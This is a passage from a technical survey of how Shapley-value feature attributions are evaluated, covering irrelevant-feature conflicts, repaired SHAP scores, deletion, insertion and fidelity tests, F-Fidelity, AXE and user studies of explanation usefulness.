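Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. Their classifier outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Holding features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of features does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, the largest in absolute terms, while the others get −0.120 each.

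This happens because the value function averages over all 16 possible inputs. The output is 1 for three of them, so the base value is 3/16. All three have feature 1 equal to 0, so adding feature 1 to the empty coalition, which fixes it at 0, doubles the average to 3/8. Feature 1 is not a null player, because changing it changes the output for inputs such as (0, 0, 0, 1). The example therefore breaks none of Shapley's conditions. The dispute is about whether a feature's effect on the output for other inputs belongs in an explanation of this one.

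Measuring fidelity by R2 against exact Shapley values assumes that those values are the right standard. Suppose an explainer assigned zero to feature 1 and divided the total of −0.1875 equally among the three relevant features. Its R2 would be only 0.38, although by Marques-Silva and Huang's standard its attributions would be better than the exact Shapley values.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features to find out how common such conflicts are. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature got a nonzero value for at least one input, and in 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The second problem was less common in individual explanations, occurring in 105,184 of more than a million combinations of function and input, or about one in ten.

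In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) then examined published decision trees. In a medical tree with nine features, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%). For one patient, the absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) was irrelevant but had a Shapley value of −0.143, while the absence of vomiting was relevant but had a value of only 0.045. In a textbook tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 82 of 486 inputs.

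These percentages cover all 768 possible combinations of feature values, each counted once, including combinations that may never occur, so they don't measure the share of real patients or fruit with misleading explanations. The Shapley values also assume that all combinations are equally likely. KernelSHAP normally uses a background set of real data instead, and using one could change the number of conflicts.

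A critic could also reject the definition of relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that it follows a long-established definition in logic. They also support it with a proof about adversarial examples, which are changed inputs that get a different prediction. A minimal set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature, and every relevant feature appears in at least one such set. Relevance is therefore a reasonable standard for someone who wants to know what could change the prediction, but it doesn't measure how much each feature moves the output, which many users of Shapley values want to know.

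### Repaired SHAP scores

Huang and Marques-Silva at first concluded that the whole idea of Shapley values for explanation was flawed. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) instead blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula.

Their main example is a regression tree with two features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, and otherwise it is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on feature 2. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The usual value function averages the output over all inputs that have the same values for the features present. Létoffé and colleagues replace it with one that is 1 if those features guarantee the output and 0 if they don't.

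| Features present | Average output | Prediction guaranteed? | Repaired value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | no | 0 |
| feature 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1.25 | no | 0 |
| both | 1 | yes | 1 |

When the value function is the average output, feature 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 gets 0.25. With the repaired value function, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

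*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), by the same three researchers, extends the example from trees with a few possible outputs to smooth models and to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Choosing a different model from the same family can make the irrelevant feature's Shapley value arbitrarily large while the relevant feature's stays at zero. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often training produces such models.

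Létoffé and colleagues proved that a feature's repaired score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the four-feature classifier above, feature 1 would get zero and the other three would get one third each. For a numerical prediction, the user can set a tolerance, so that outputs within, say, one minute of the original count as the same.

The repair has drawbacks. The scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They add up to 1 instead of a number of minutes, because the value function records only whether the prediction is guaranteed. They are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard for a family of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently.

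They also tried a version that needs less computation, which runs the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model. The modified model outputs 1 if the prediction is the same as for the explained input, and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while the version using the modified model did so for none.

However, all six trees had more than two classes. With only two classes, the modified model is either the original classifier or its exact opposite, so the absolute Shapley values don't change. In the four-feature example, the irrelevant feature would still have the largest absolute value. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that the cheaper version does not guarantee a correct ranking.

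Later work has looked for alternatives that are easier to compute. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes scores that are based on adversarial examples and are efficient to compute for decision trees. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still describe the search for rigorous replacements as ongoing, so these scores cannot yet practically replace KernelSHAP as a reference for large models.

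### Replies to the objections

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the critics expect them to serve a purpose they were not designed for. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, and it explains why the output is 6 instead of the base value of 0. Attributing 3 to each feature is a sensible explanation of that difference at both (2, 3) and (1, 6), because both features are equally necessary for the output. A similar defense applies to the four-feature example, since feature 1 does raise the average output.

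People who reply this way describe the mathematics fairly, but they also accept the conclusion of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. If attributions describe averaged contributions, users can't rely on them to decide what to change or to tell which features a model ignores near a given input. Some advocates have claimed more. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko promised that the attributions would reflect any effect the features might have on the output. That promise fails in the regression tree, where feature 1 has a large effect on the output but an attribution of zero.

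Another reply is that some failures come from the value function, so a better one can remove them. This answers Huang and Marques-Silva's objection, as the repaired scores show. It also helps with the duplicate column, because if the value function instead fills in absent features independently of those present, a copy that the model never uses gets zero and the other attributions stay the same.

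But a new value function doesn't solve the product example. As long as both features can vary, neither alone guarantees an output of 6, so the repaired scores are one half each at both inputs. The repaired scores fall outside Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem because they don't sum to the prediction minus the average output, but that doesn't help much with a local question. In a model with a single feature, the repaired score is 1 whenever the output can change, whether it is rising, falling or flat near the explained input.

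Defenders can also report interaction terms alongside the Shapley values. These are the bonuses for groups of features, like the 5 minutes for distance and traffic together in the delivery example. In the regression tree, feature 1 has a bonus of 0.25, feature 2 has 0.5 and the pair has −0.5. Splitting the pair's bonus equally between the two features gives their Shapley values of 0 and 0.25. A user who sees all three bonuses can tell that feature 1's Shapley value is zero because two effects cancel.

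Interaction terms are therefore a good answer to failures caused by averaging. They soon become hard to read as features are added, since four features have 11 possible interactions and ten have 1,013. They also don't distinguish the two inputs in the product example, because both inputs have bonuses of 0 for each feature and 6 for the pair. A user who knows how far x₁ is from its baseline could divide 6 by that distance, 2 or 1, to get the correct changes of 3 and 6, but this works only because the product is linear in each feature.

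Adding interaction terms doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem, because the theorem holds even for models with one feature, which have no interactions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby inputs instead. In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 model runs will detect such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical only for a narrow question.

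## The case for testing explanations against the model's behaviour

Anyone who can run the model can also test an explanation by changing the inputs. In the delivery example, distance has a larger attribution than traffic, so removing distance should change the predicted time more than removing traffic would. On this view, an explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts what the model does.

Testing an explanation against the model's behaviour needs no reference attributions, so researchers can use it on images, where Jethani and colleagues found reference Shapley values infeasible, and on methods such as LIME that don't aim for Shapley values. The test also applies to exact Shapley values, which can fail it.

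But attributions alone don't determine predictions about the model. Each test adds its own rules for how to change the input and what should happen as a result, and these choices affect which explainer scores best.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test uses only the order of the attributions:

1. Rank the features from the largest attribution to the smallest.
2. Remove the top feature, for example by replacing it with an average value or, in an image, with black pixels. Record the model's output.
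3. Remove the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them from the top of the ranking, so a large area is better. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, traces the deletion test to a 2016 paper by Wojciech Samek and colleagues.

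For the first delivery, with absent features filled in from the same two background rows as before, the curves are:

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance, traffic | 30, 20, 17 | 21.75 | 17, 22, 30 | 22.75 |
| traffic, distance | 30, 22, 17 | 22.75 | 17, 20, 30 | 21.75 |

Putting distance first does better on both tests, so the Shapley values of 7.5 and 5.5 pass. But 9 and 4 would give exactly the same curves, and so would 12 and 1. The curves also cover few of the possible coalitions. With 20 features, a deletion curve covers only 21 of more than a million.

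### Predicting the size of the change

Other tests use the attributions as numbers. In one of them, which Cai and colleagues credit to Umang Bhatt and colleagues (2020), the tester removes random sets of features and records how much the output changes each time. The score is the correlation between these changes and the summed attributions of the removed features. The delivery model has only three sets to remove:

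| Features removed | Fall in output | Sum, if attributions are 7.5 and 5.5 | Sum, if 9 and 4 | Sum, if 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 5 |
| traffic | 8 | 5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| both | 13 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| **Correlation with the fall** | | 0.989 | 0.984 | 1 |

The attributions 5 and 3 get the best score, 1, though they account for only 8 of the 13 minutes. Their sums are always exactly 5 minutes too low, and a constant error doesn't affect correlation. Scale doesn't affect it either, so 50 and 30 would also score 1. The wrong split of 9 and 4 scores almost as well as the Shapley values.

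Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, use a simpler version that removes one feature at a time. They recommend it for finding the single feature that would change the output most. For models with strong interactions, they suggest infidelity, a measure that Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019.

Infidelity treats attributions as slopes. The tester adds a random change δ to the features, multiplies each feature's change by its attribution, and adds up the results to predict the change in output. The score is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better:

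$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Bigl[\bigl(\delta\cdot\phi-(f(x)-f(x-\delta))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

At 4 km and traffic level 3, an extra kilometer adds 5 minutes to the predicted time and an extra traffic level adds 4. The gradient attributions, 5 and 4, therefore have an infidelity close to zero for small changes. The Shapley values are in minutes rather than minutes per unit, so each must first be divided by how far its feature is from the background average. This gives 3.75 minutes per kilometer and 2.75 per traffic level. These rates predict small changes poorly, so infidelity favors the gradient when the random changes are small.

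*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem is general. If a score measures how well attributions reproduce the model's outputs on artificial inputs made by changing a real one, an explainer defined to optimize that score will win by definition. The tester's choice of changes therefore largely determines which explainer wins. With squared error and random Gaussian changes, the winner is LIME, which becomes the gradient as the changes shrink. If the changes switch features to their averages, with suitable weights, the winner is SHAP.

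### R2 between an additive stand-in and the model

R2 can also compare outputs rather than attributions. For any coalition, the base value plus the attributions of the features present serves as a simple approximation of the model's output. The tester masks random sets of features, runs the model on the masked inputs, and computes R2 between the approximations and the model's outputs.

The four coalitions of the first delivery have values of 17, 22, 20 and 30. With the Shapley values of 7.5 and 5.5, the stand-in gives 17, 24.5, 22.5 and 30, for an R2 of 0.865. Splitting the same total of 13 into 9 and 4 lowers the R2 to 0.817, and splitting it into 13 and 0 lowers it to 0.213.

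The exact Shapley values have an output R2 below 1 because distance and traffic interact. A comparison with reference values would not show this shortfall. It is larger for the product model x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the exact Shapley values of 3 and 3 have an output R2 of 0.33. A user who saw that score would know not to rely on the attributions to predict what happens when one feature is absent.

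The Shapley values are not the best attributions by this measure either. In the delivery example, attributions of 6.67 and 4.67 reach an R2 of 0.910, although they add up to 11.3 minutes instead of 13. The plain R2 counts every coalition equally and doesn't require the attributions to add up to the right total. The Shapley values would have the smallest squared error under KernelSHAP's weights and sum constraint, because KernelSHAP finds them by minimising that error.

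The masked inputs should be ones that the explainer did not use to compute its attributions. With 20 features, a regression on 20 coalitions can usually match all of them exactly, so an R2 of 1 on those coalitions gives little information about the other million. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) define a similar R2 for LIME in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, using altered inputs near the one being explained, but they don't state that they kept these inputs separate from the ones used to fit LIME.

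A stand-in for a classifier can match every nearby prediction and still be uninformative. Suppose a model flags deliveries that it predicts will take more than an hour. For an address 30 minutes away, a stand-in that never flags anything agrees with the model on all similar deliveries, but it doesn't show what would get this one flagged. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by moving nearby points just across the model's decision boundary and back, then fitting the stand-in to the resulting pairs. In the paper's tests, this method had the highest fidelity for 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and network.

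### Attributions that only have to add up

Nanduri and colleagues used a different score to evaluate KernelSHAP explanations of two neural networks, one that detects faults in a power system and one that predicts the energy use of buildings. For each input, they added the attributions to the base value and compared the total with the network's prediction. Their fidelity score is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error of these totals to the variance of the predictions. It was 1.00 for the fault detector and 0.998 for the energy model, and they concluded that the explanations were faithful.

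The score uses only the full coalition, where every feature is present, although it resembles the R2 on masked inputs. Any attributions with the right total therefore get a perfect score. An explainer that assigned all 13 minutes of the first delivery and all −4 minutes of the second to distance would score 1, but its R2 against the Shapley values would be 0.23. KernelSHAP normally forces its attributions to have the right total, so a score close to 1 mostly confirms that the constraint worked.

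Nanduri and colleagues also measured stability by changing each input slightly and recomputing its attributions. The attributions moved by 28% of their average size for the energy network and by 2% for a random forest trained on the same data, yet the sum-to-prediction fidelity scores were 0.998 and 0.999. The network's attributions aren't necessarily wrong, since the network itself may respond sharply to small changes, but the score would be the same whether or not they were.

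Checking the total is still useful for explainers that don't enforce it, such as a neural network trained to output attributions directly. A wrong total proves that at least one attribution is wrong.

### Tests with known answers

A more demanding check uses models whose true contributions are known. If a model adds up separate functions, each of which uses one or a few features, anyone can read off how much each function contributed to a prediction. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 such formulas, with varying numbers of features and interactions, and trained additive models on data about house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits. They then compared the true contributions with those from LIME, SHAP and three other explainers.

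SHAP came closest to the true contributions, with an average cosine distance of at most 0.003 on the trained models for tabular data and 0.049 on the digits. LIME's distances ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the generated formulas, all five explainers got worse as the models had more features, more interactions, or interactions between more features at once.

Carmichael and Scheirer also tested whether explainers whose totals predict the model's output accurately have accurate attributions. Across seven combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. These correlations are rough because each comparison included only four or five explainers, but they support the conclusion that accurate totals do not guarantee accurate attributions.

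SHAP's success is partly built into this test. When a model has no interactions and the value function fills in absent features independently of those present, Shapley's additivity and null player conditions give each feature exactly what its own function contributes, minus the background average. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before scoring the explanations. Exact Shapley values for the same background set would therefore score perfectly, and SHAP's remaining errors probably come from estimation.

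Interactions make the test less precise. When two features share a function, the formula determines only their joint contribution, so Carmichael and Scheirer compare it with the sum of the explainer's two attributions. In the delivery model, distance also has a term of its own, so both terms must be compared together. They contribute 8 + 12 = 20 minutes. The two features' Shapley values sum to 13, and adding back the terms' background average of 7 minutes gives the same 20. Attributions of 13 and 0 would also pass, because the formula doesn't determine how to divide the minutes that depend on both features, which is what attribution methods disagree about.

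Synthetic data can help in cases that formulas don't cover. Many scores require the model's average output given the values of some features, and real data may have few or no rows with those values. Liu and colleagues released XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets drawn from known distributions, so that researchers can calculate these averages exactly. Researchers can also change one property at a time, such as how strongly the features are correlated, and see when an explainer starts to fail. XAI-Bench includes exact Shapley values as one of several standards. Liu and colleagues call comparison with them the best choice for methods that aim to approximate Shapley values, and recommend other scores for other purposes.

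Carmichael and Scheirer point out that ordinary neural networks have more interactions than their simple test models, and interactions between more features, so we should not expect an explainer that does poorly on the test models to do well on a neural network.

Success on a simple model is weaker evidence than failure. If a model has no interactions, the regression behind KernelSHAP fits the value of every coalition exactly, so even a small sample of coalitions can give the correct Shapley values. With interactions, the fit is no longer exact, and the result depends on which coalitions KernelSHAP samples. An explainer can therefore get a perfect score on simple models that lack the main source of error in complex ones.

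### When different explanations get the same score

A test can help someone choose between explanations only if it gives them different scores. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, found a case where the scores hardly differed. They trained several classifiers to predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. For 30 test inputs, they replaced the k highest-ranked features with their averages and used one minus the relative change in the output as the score.

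For XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, the score was 0.620 after removing the top 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 of the 83 features ranked by SHAP. With LIME's rankings, it varied only between 0.620 and 0.622. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model being overconfident, with its output shifting by about the same amount whichever features are removed. They warn that the score then can't be used to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

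The flat curve could also come from a good ranking. If three features carry all the influence and the ranking puts them first, removing the rest changes nothing. Removing three features at random would help show which reading is right, but the audit gives scores only for the SHAP and LIME rankings.

The audit also shows that the direction of such a score is easy to confuse. By its formula, a score of 1 means that removing the top features changed nothing, so a good ranking should score low, but the text describes a score near 1 as evidence that those features matter. For the neural network, removing SHAP's top three features changed the output by about 16% on average, compared with less than 2% for LIME's top three. SHAP therefore seems to have found the more influential features, but LIME got the higher fidelity score and, mostly for that reason, the higher overall "Trust Score".

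In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of ranking columns by their overall importance in models that make predictions from several linked database tables. Two were Shapley estimators, one of them KernelSHAP. The third removed one column at a time, and the fourth, mask learning, searched for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions. They then measured how far the predictions moved when they removed the top-ranked columns, and when they kept only those.

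Methods with similar rankings generally had similar fidelity. But in one task, predicting how many patients in a clinical trial would have severe adverse events, KernelSHAP and mask learning had almost the same fidelity even though they disagreed about the top 20% of columns. Their similarity was 0.68 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no columns in common.

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues explain that different sets of columns can have the same predictive power. Two different rankings of the columns may then both be reasonable accounts of the model, but someone who wants to know which columns it relies on has no basis for choosing between them. Comparing the rankings with reference Shapley values would distinguish between them, but only by assuming that Shapley values are the right standard.

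### Unfamiliar inputs and F-Fidelity

Removing features can also create inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. A classifier may fail on a photo with black patches because the patches are strange, even if the pixels beneath them were unimportant. The deletion test can't distinguish this from a failure caused by losing important pixels, so a poor explanation may get a good score. KernelSHAP can also create unnatural inputs when it fills in absent features.

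Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model is trained on data with these gaps, they should no longer distort its predictions. But under ROAR, many popular explainers did no better than random rankings.

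Cai and colleagues trace much of this to features with negative attributions. In a photo of a kite, some pixels may count against "kite" because they are stronger evidence for something else. ROAR removes features in order from the most positive to the most negative, so these pixels remain until the end. They still contain information about the kite, and the retrained model learns to use it. Its accuracy stays high, which makes the explanation look bad.

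Cai and colleagues' solution is to keep the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and to adjust the existing model instead of training a new one. In the fastest version, they update only the last layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. On three small image datasets, the test ranked Integrated Gradients above two simpler gradient methods. They count that as a success because Integrated Gradients has stronger theoretical support, but that means they judged the test by whether it produced the expected winner. On a larger transformer model, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than a random ranking.

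Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, found a way to check the tests themselves. They took an explanation from an established method and made a series of versions with more and more random noise. If noise makes an explanation worse, the correct order of these versions is known, and a good test should recover it.

Their own test, F-Fidelity, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of each input.
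2. To score an explanation, remove a random selection of its top-ranked features, never exceeding that share.
3. Measure how much the copy's accuracy drops.

The fine-tuned copy was trained on inputs with similar gaps, so the gaps should disrupt its predictions less. Because the training gaps are random, they carry no information from any particular explainer, so the same copy can score every explainer. The next table shows how well four tests recovered the correct order when they removed the most important features. A value of −1 means the correct order, and 1 means the exact reverse. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad-Squared are explainers for images, and R-Fidelity removes features at random like F-Fidelity but without the fine-tuning.

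| Test | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.68 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | −0.66 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the first column, plain removal and ROAR mostly gave noisier explanations better scores. Only F-Fidelity got the order mostly right, though far from perfectly. When Zheng and colleagues removed the least important features instead, all four tests recovered the correct order for these images. This fits Cai and colleagues' advice to keep the top-ranked features.

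The problem also depends on the type of data. For recurrent neural networks that classify text, plain removal was already almost perfect, and F-Fidelity brought no improvement. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking how much accuracy a model loses when random parts of its inputs are missing, and using plain removal, the simpler test, if the loss is small.

F-Fidelity runs its tests on a fine-tuned copy of the model. If the copy has learned to rely on different features, the score no longer describes the model that people use. An auditor who can only send inputs to a company's model and read its outputs can't fine-tune it.

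### AXE

Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their method, AXE, tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output from other real rows:

1. For one row, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Using only those columns, find the k most similar rows in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the row from its outputs for these neighbors.
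4. Repeat this for every row, each with its own top features. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is positive and ignores feature 2, and the data form four clusters, one for each combination of signs. For a row where both features equal 2, an explanation that names feature 1 leads to neighbors with the same output, so the AXE score is close to 1. An explanation that names feature 2 leads to neighbors with mixed outputs and a score near 0.5. Small random changes to the row can't distinguish the two explanations, because they don't move either feature far enough to change the output. Larger changes can, but they often produce inputs far from the data.

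AXE follows three principles. The best-scoring explanation should be able to change with the input, and it should be able to change with the model. The score should stay the same if the model's behavior changes only on inputs unlike the real data.

The first two principles underlie an objection to comparing explanations with ideal ones. Some benchmarks take the coefficients of a linear model as the ideal explanation for every row, although a feature's contribution also depends on its value. Common scores compare only the signs and order of the features. If the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive numbers and the larger one first gets a perfect score. It would also get a perfect score for a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01, which nearly ignores the second feature. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate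 Models in a Rashomon Set*, add that a fixed ideal hides differences between models that make similar predictions for different reasons.

This objection doesn't apply to R2 against reference Shapley values. The reference is computed separately for each input and each model, and R2 compares the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. The third principle is a more serious problem for the measure, because KernelSHAP usually runs the model on artificial combinations of features.

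The third principle matters most when someone tries to deceive an auditor. Rawal and colleagues used a known attack in which a model decides real cases by a protected feature, such as race, but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP create. The explainer then names a harmless feature. Across ten versions of the attack on credit and criminal justice data, AXE always gave a higher score to explanations that named the protected feature. Two scores based on changing the inputs failed in three and seven of the ten versions. In one credit model, the score based on changing the top feature was 0.032 for the true explanation and 0.148 for the false one, while the AXE scores were 1.00 and 0.68.

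AXE was designed to avoid the weakness these attacks exploit, so the perfect record is weaker evidence about ordinary models. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. If a dataset contains an exact copy of the protected column and the model ignores the copy, an explanation that names the copy gets the same score as one that names the original, because both lead to the same neighbors. AXE uses only the model's predictions for the rows in the dataset, so two models that agree on all of those rows get identical scores for the same explanation, even if they use different columns. Removing a column and running the model again could reveal that difference, but this requires the artificial inputs that AXE excludes.

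AXE also uses only the order of the attributions, so it gives 7.5 and 5.5 minutes the same score as 12 and 1. Rawal and colleagues based it on user studies, which suggest that useful explanations help people predict what a model will do, but in AXE a nearest-neighbor rule makes the predictions, not a person.

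## The case for judging explanations by the decisions people make

Researchers can also give explanations to people and measure how well they decide. Some consider this the most important test. A bank, for example, shows explanations to its fraud analysts so that they will stop more fraud and block fewer honest customers. If a more accurate explainer doesn't improve their decisions, its higher R2 is of little use to the bank.

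Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, formalize this view by defining an explanation's value as the improvement it brings to a person's expected score on a specific decision task. They prove that a perfectly rational decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because the explainer computes it from the input and prediction that the decision-maker already has. Explanations can therefore help only people who miss some of the information in the data. Even with an explanation, people cannot exceed the best score possible from the data.

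Unlike fidelity, usefulness in this sense depends on the decision. Suppose an explainer divides the first delivery's 13 minutes into 12 for distance and 1 for traffic, instead of 7.5 and 5.5. A dispatcher who warns every customer with a predicted time above 25 minutes will warn this one either way. But if the traffic sensor has failed, the dispatcher has to decide whether the prediction is still usable. An attribution of 1 minute suggests that it is, which is misleading because filling in traffic from the background rows would lower the prediction from 30 minutes to 22.

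### An audit of eight Shapley definitions

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether Shapley explanations help people assess risk. They compared eight definitions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in absent features. For each definition, they trained a neural network on the KernelSHAP loss, much as in FastSHAP, so that differences between algorithms would not distort the comparison.

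The study used five datasets with 6 to 54 features, covering maternal health, consumer credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw different definitions in random order without knowing which was which. Some cases had no explanation, as a control.

The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, short written reasons and the case's data. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

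The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Definition | Source of values for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | feature averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
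| Marginal | real rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | real values, drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | rows similar to the case in the features present | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | changed inputs that get a chosen prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | rows with model outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

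No definition reliably improved accuracy, but the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions clearly raised confidence. The odds ratio for conditional Shapley values was 1.58, which means that if participants felt strongly confident in 40% of reviews without an explanation, they would feel that way in about 51% with one. Joint-marginal explanations were the clearest, while participants tended to find the zero-baseline, uniform and filtered conditional ones confusing. The explanations didn't reliably save time, and the zero baseline made the median review 16% longer.

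The accuracy results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. For conditional Shapley values, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 67% to 81%. Most participants were not professional analysts, so the audit provides only limited evidence about experts.

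Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy creates a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The concern is reasonable, but they infer it from the gap between confidence and accuracy. A more direct test would measure whether explanations make people accept more of the model's wrong predictions.

They also tested whether standard metrics, including sparsity, stability, and deletion and insertion scores, predicted clarity or confidence. None was positively associated with either. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to use.

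This is good evidence against using those metrics to predict how people will perceive an explanation. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because the analysis tested the metrics against clarity and confidence, not accuracy. Given the warning about automation bias, a metric that did predict confidence wouldn't necessarily be better.

### Implications for R2

To check that the networks worked, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared each one with KernelSHAP values for the same definition, using squared error and the overlap between the most important features. They did not show participants accurate and inaccurate versions of the same explanation, so the audit can't show that errors against the reference are harmless.

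Close agreement with the reference does not guarantee better decisions. The networks approximated most definitions fairly well, yet none of them reliably improved accuracy. A developer who reports an R2 of 0.96 would need separate evidence to claim that the explanations help analysts.

The effects on confidence are harder to attribute to the definitions alone. The conditional and counterfactual versions raised confidence most, but their networks also agreed least with their references, so approximation error may have contributed. Participants also saw only four attributions per case, whereas R2 includes errors in the attributions for all features, so an explainer could have a poor R2 because of features that participants never saw.

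In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of explanations. Their 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked this stretch, which was otherwise hard to find because other parts of the curve had similar peaks and valleys. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to heatmaps with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area on the right stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 more.

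Baer and colleagues did not report R2, but it can be roughly estimated from their design. The true stretch covers 30 of 200 time points. If each point counts as 1 inside the stretch and 0 outside, the squared deviations from the mean sum to 25.5. A heatmap with 85% overlap misses 4.5 points on average and wrongly marks another 4.5, so its R2 is 1 − 9/25.5, or about 0.65. This estimate ignores the noise they added to every heatmap to make it look realistic.

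| Overlap with the true stretch | Approximate R2 | Correct predictions of the AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 0.65 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 0.29 | 54.4% |
| 55% | −0.06 | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The drops from 100% overlap to 70% and 55% were statistically significant, but the drop to 85% was inconclusive. Large errors therefore harm people's understanding of a model. The experiment provides little evidence about small differences between good explainers, since ShapPFN's lowest R2 on any dataset was 0.919, far above the 0.65 for the mildest error tested.

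Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions, and just 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern it used. The experiment didn't measure how well participants made decisions of their own.

### Other trials of decision quality

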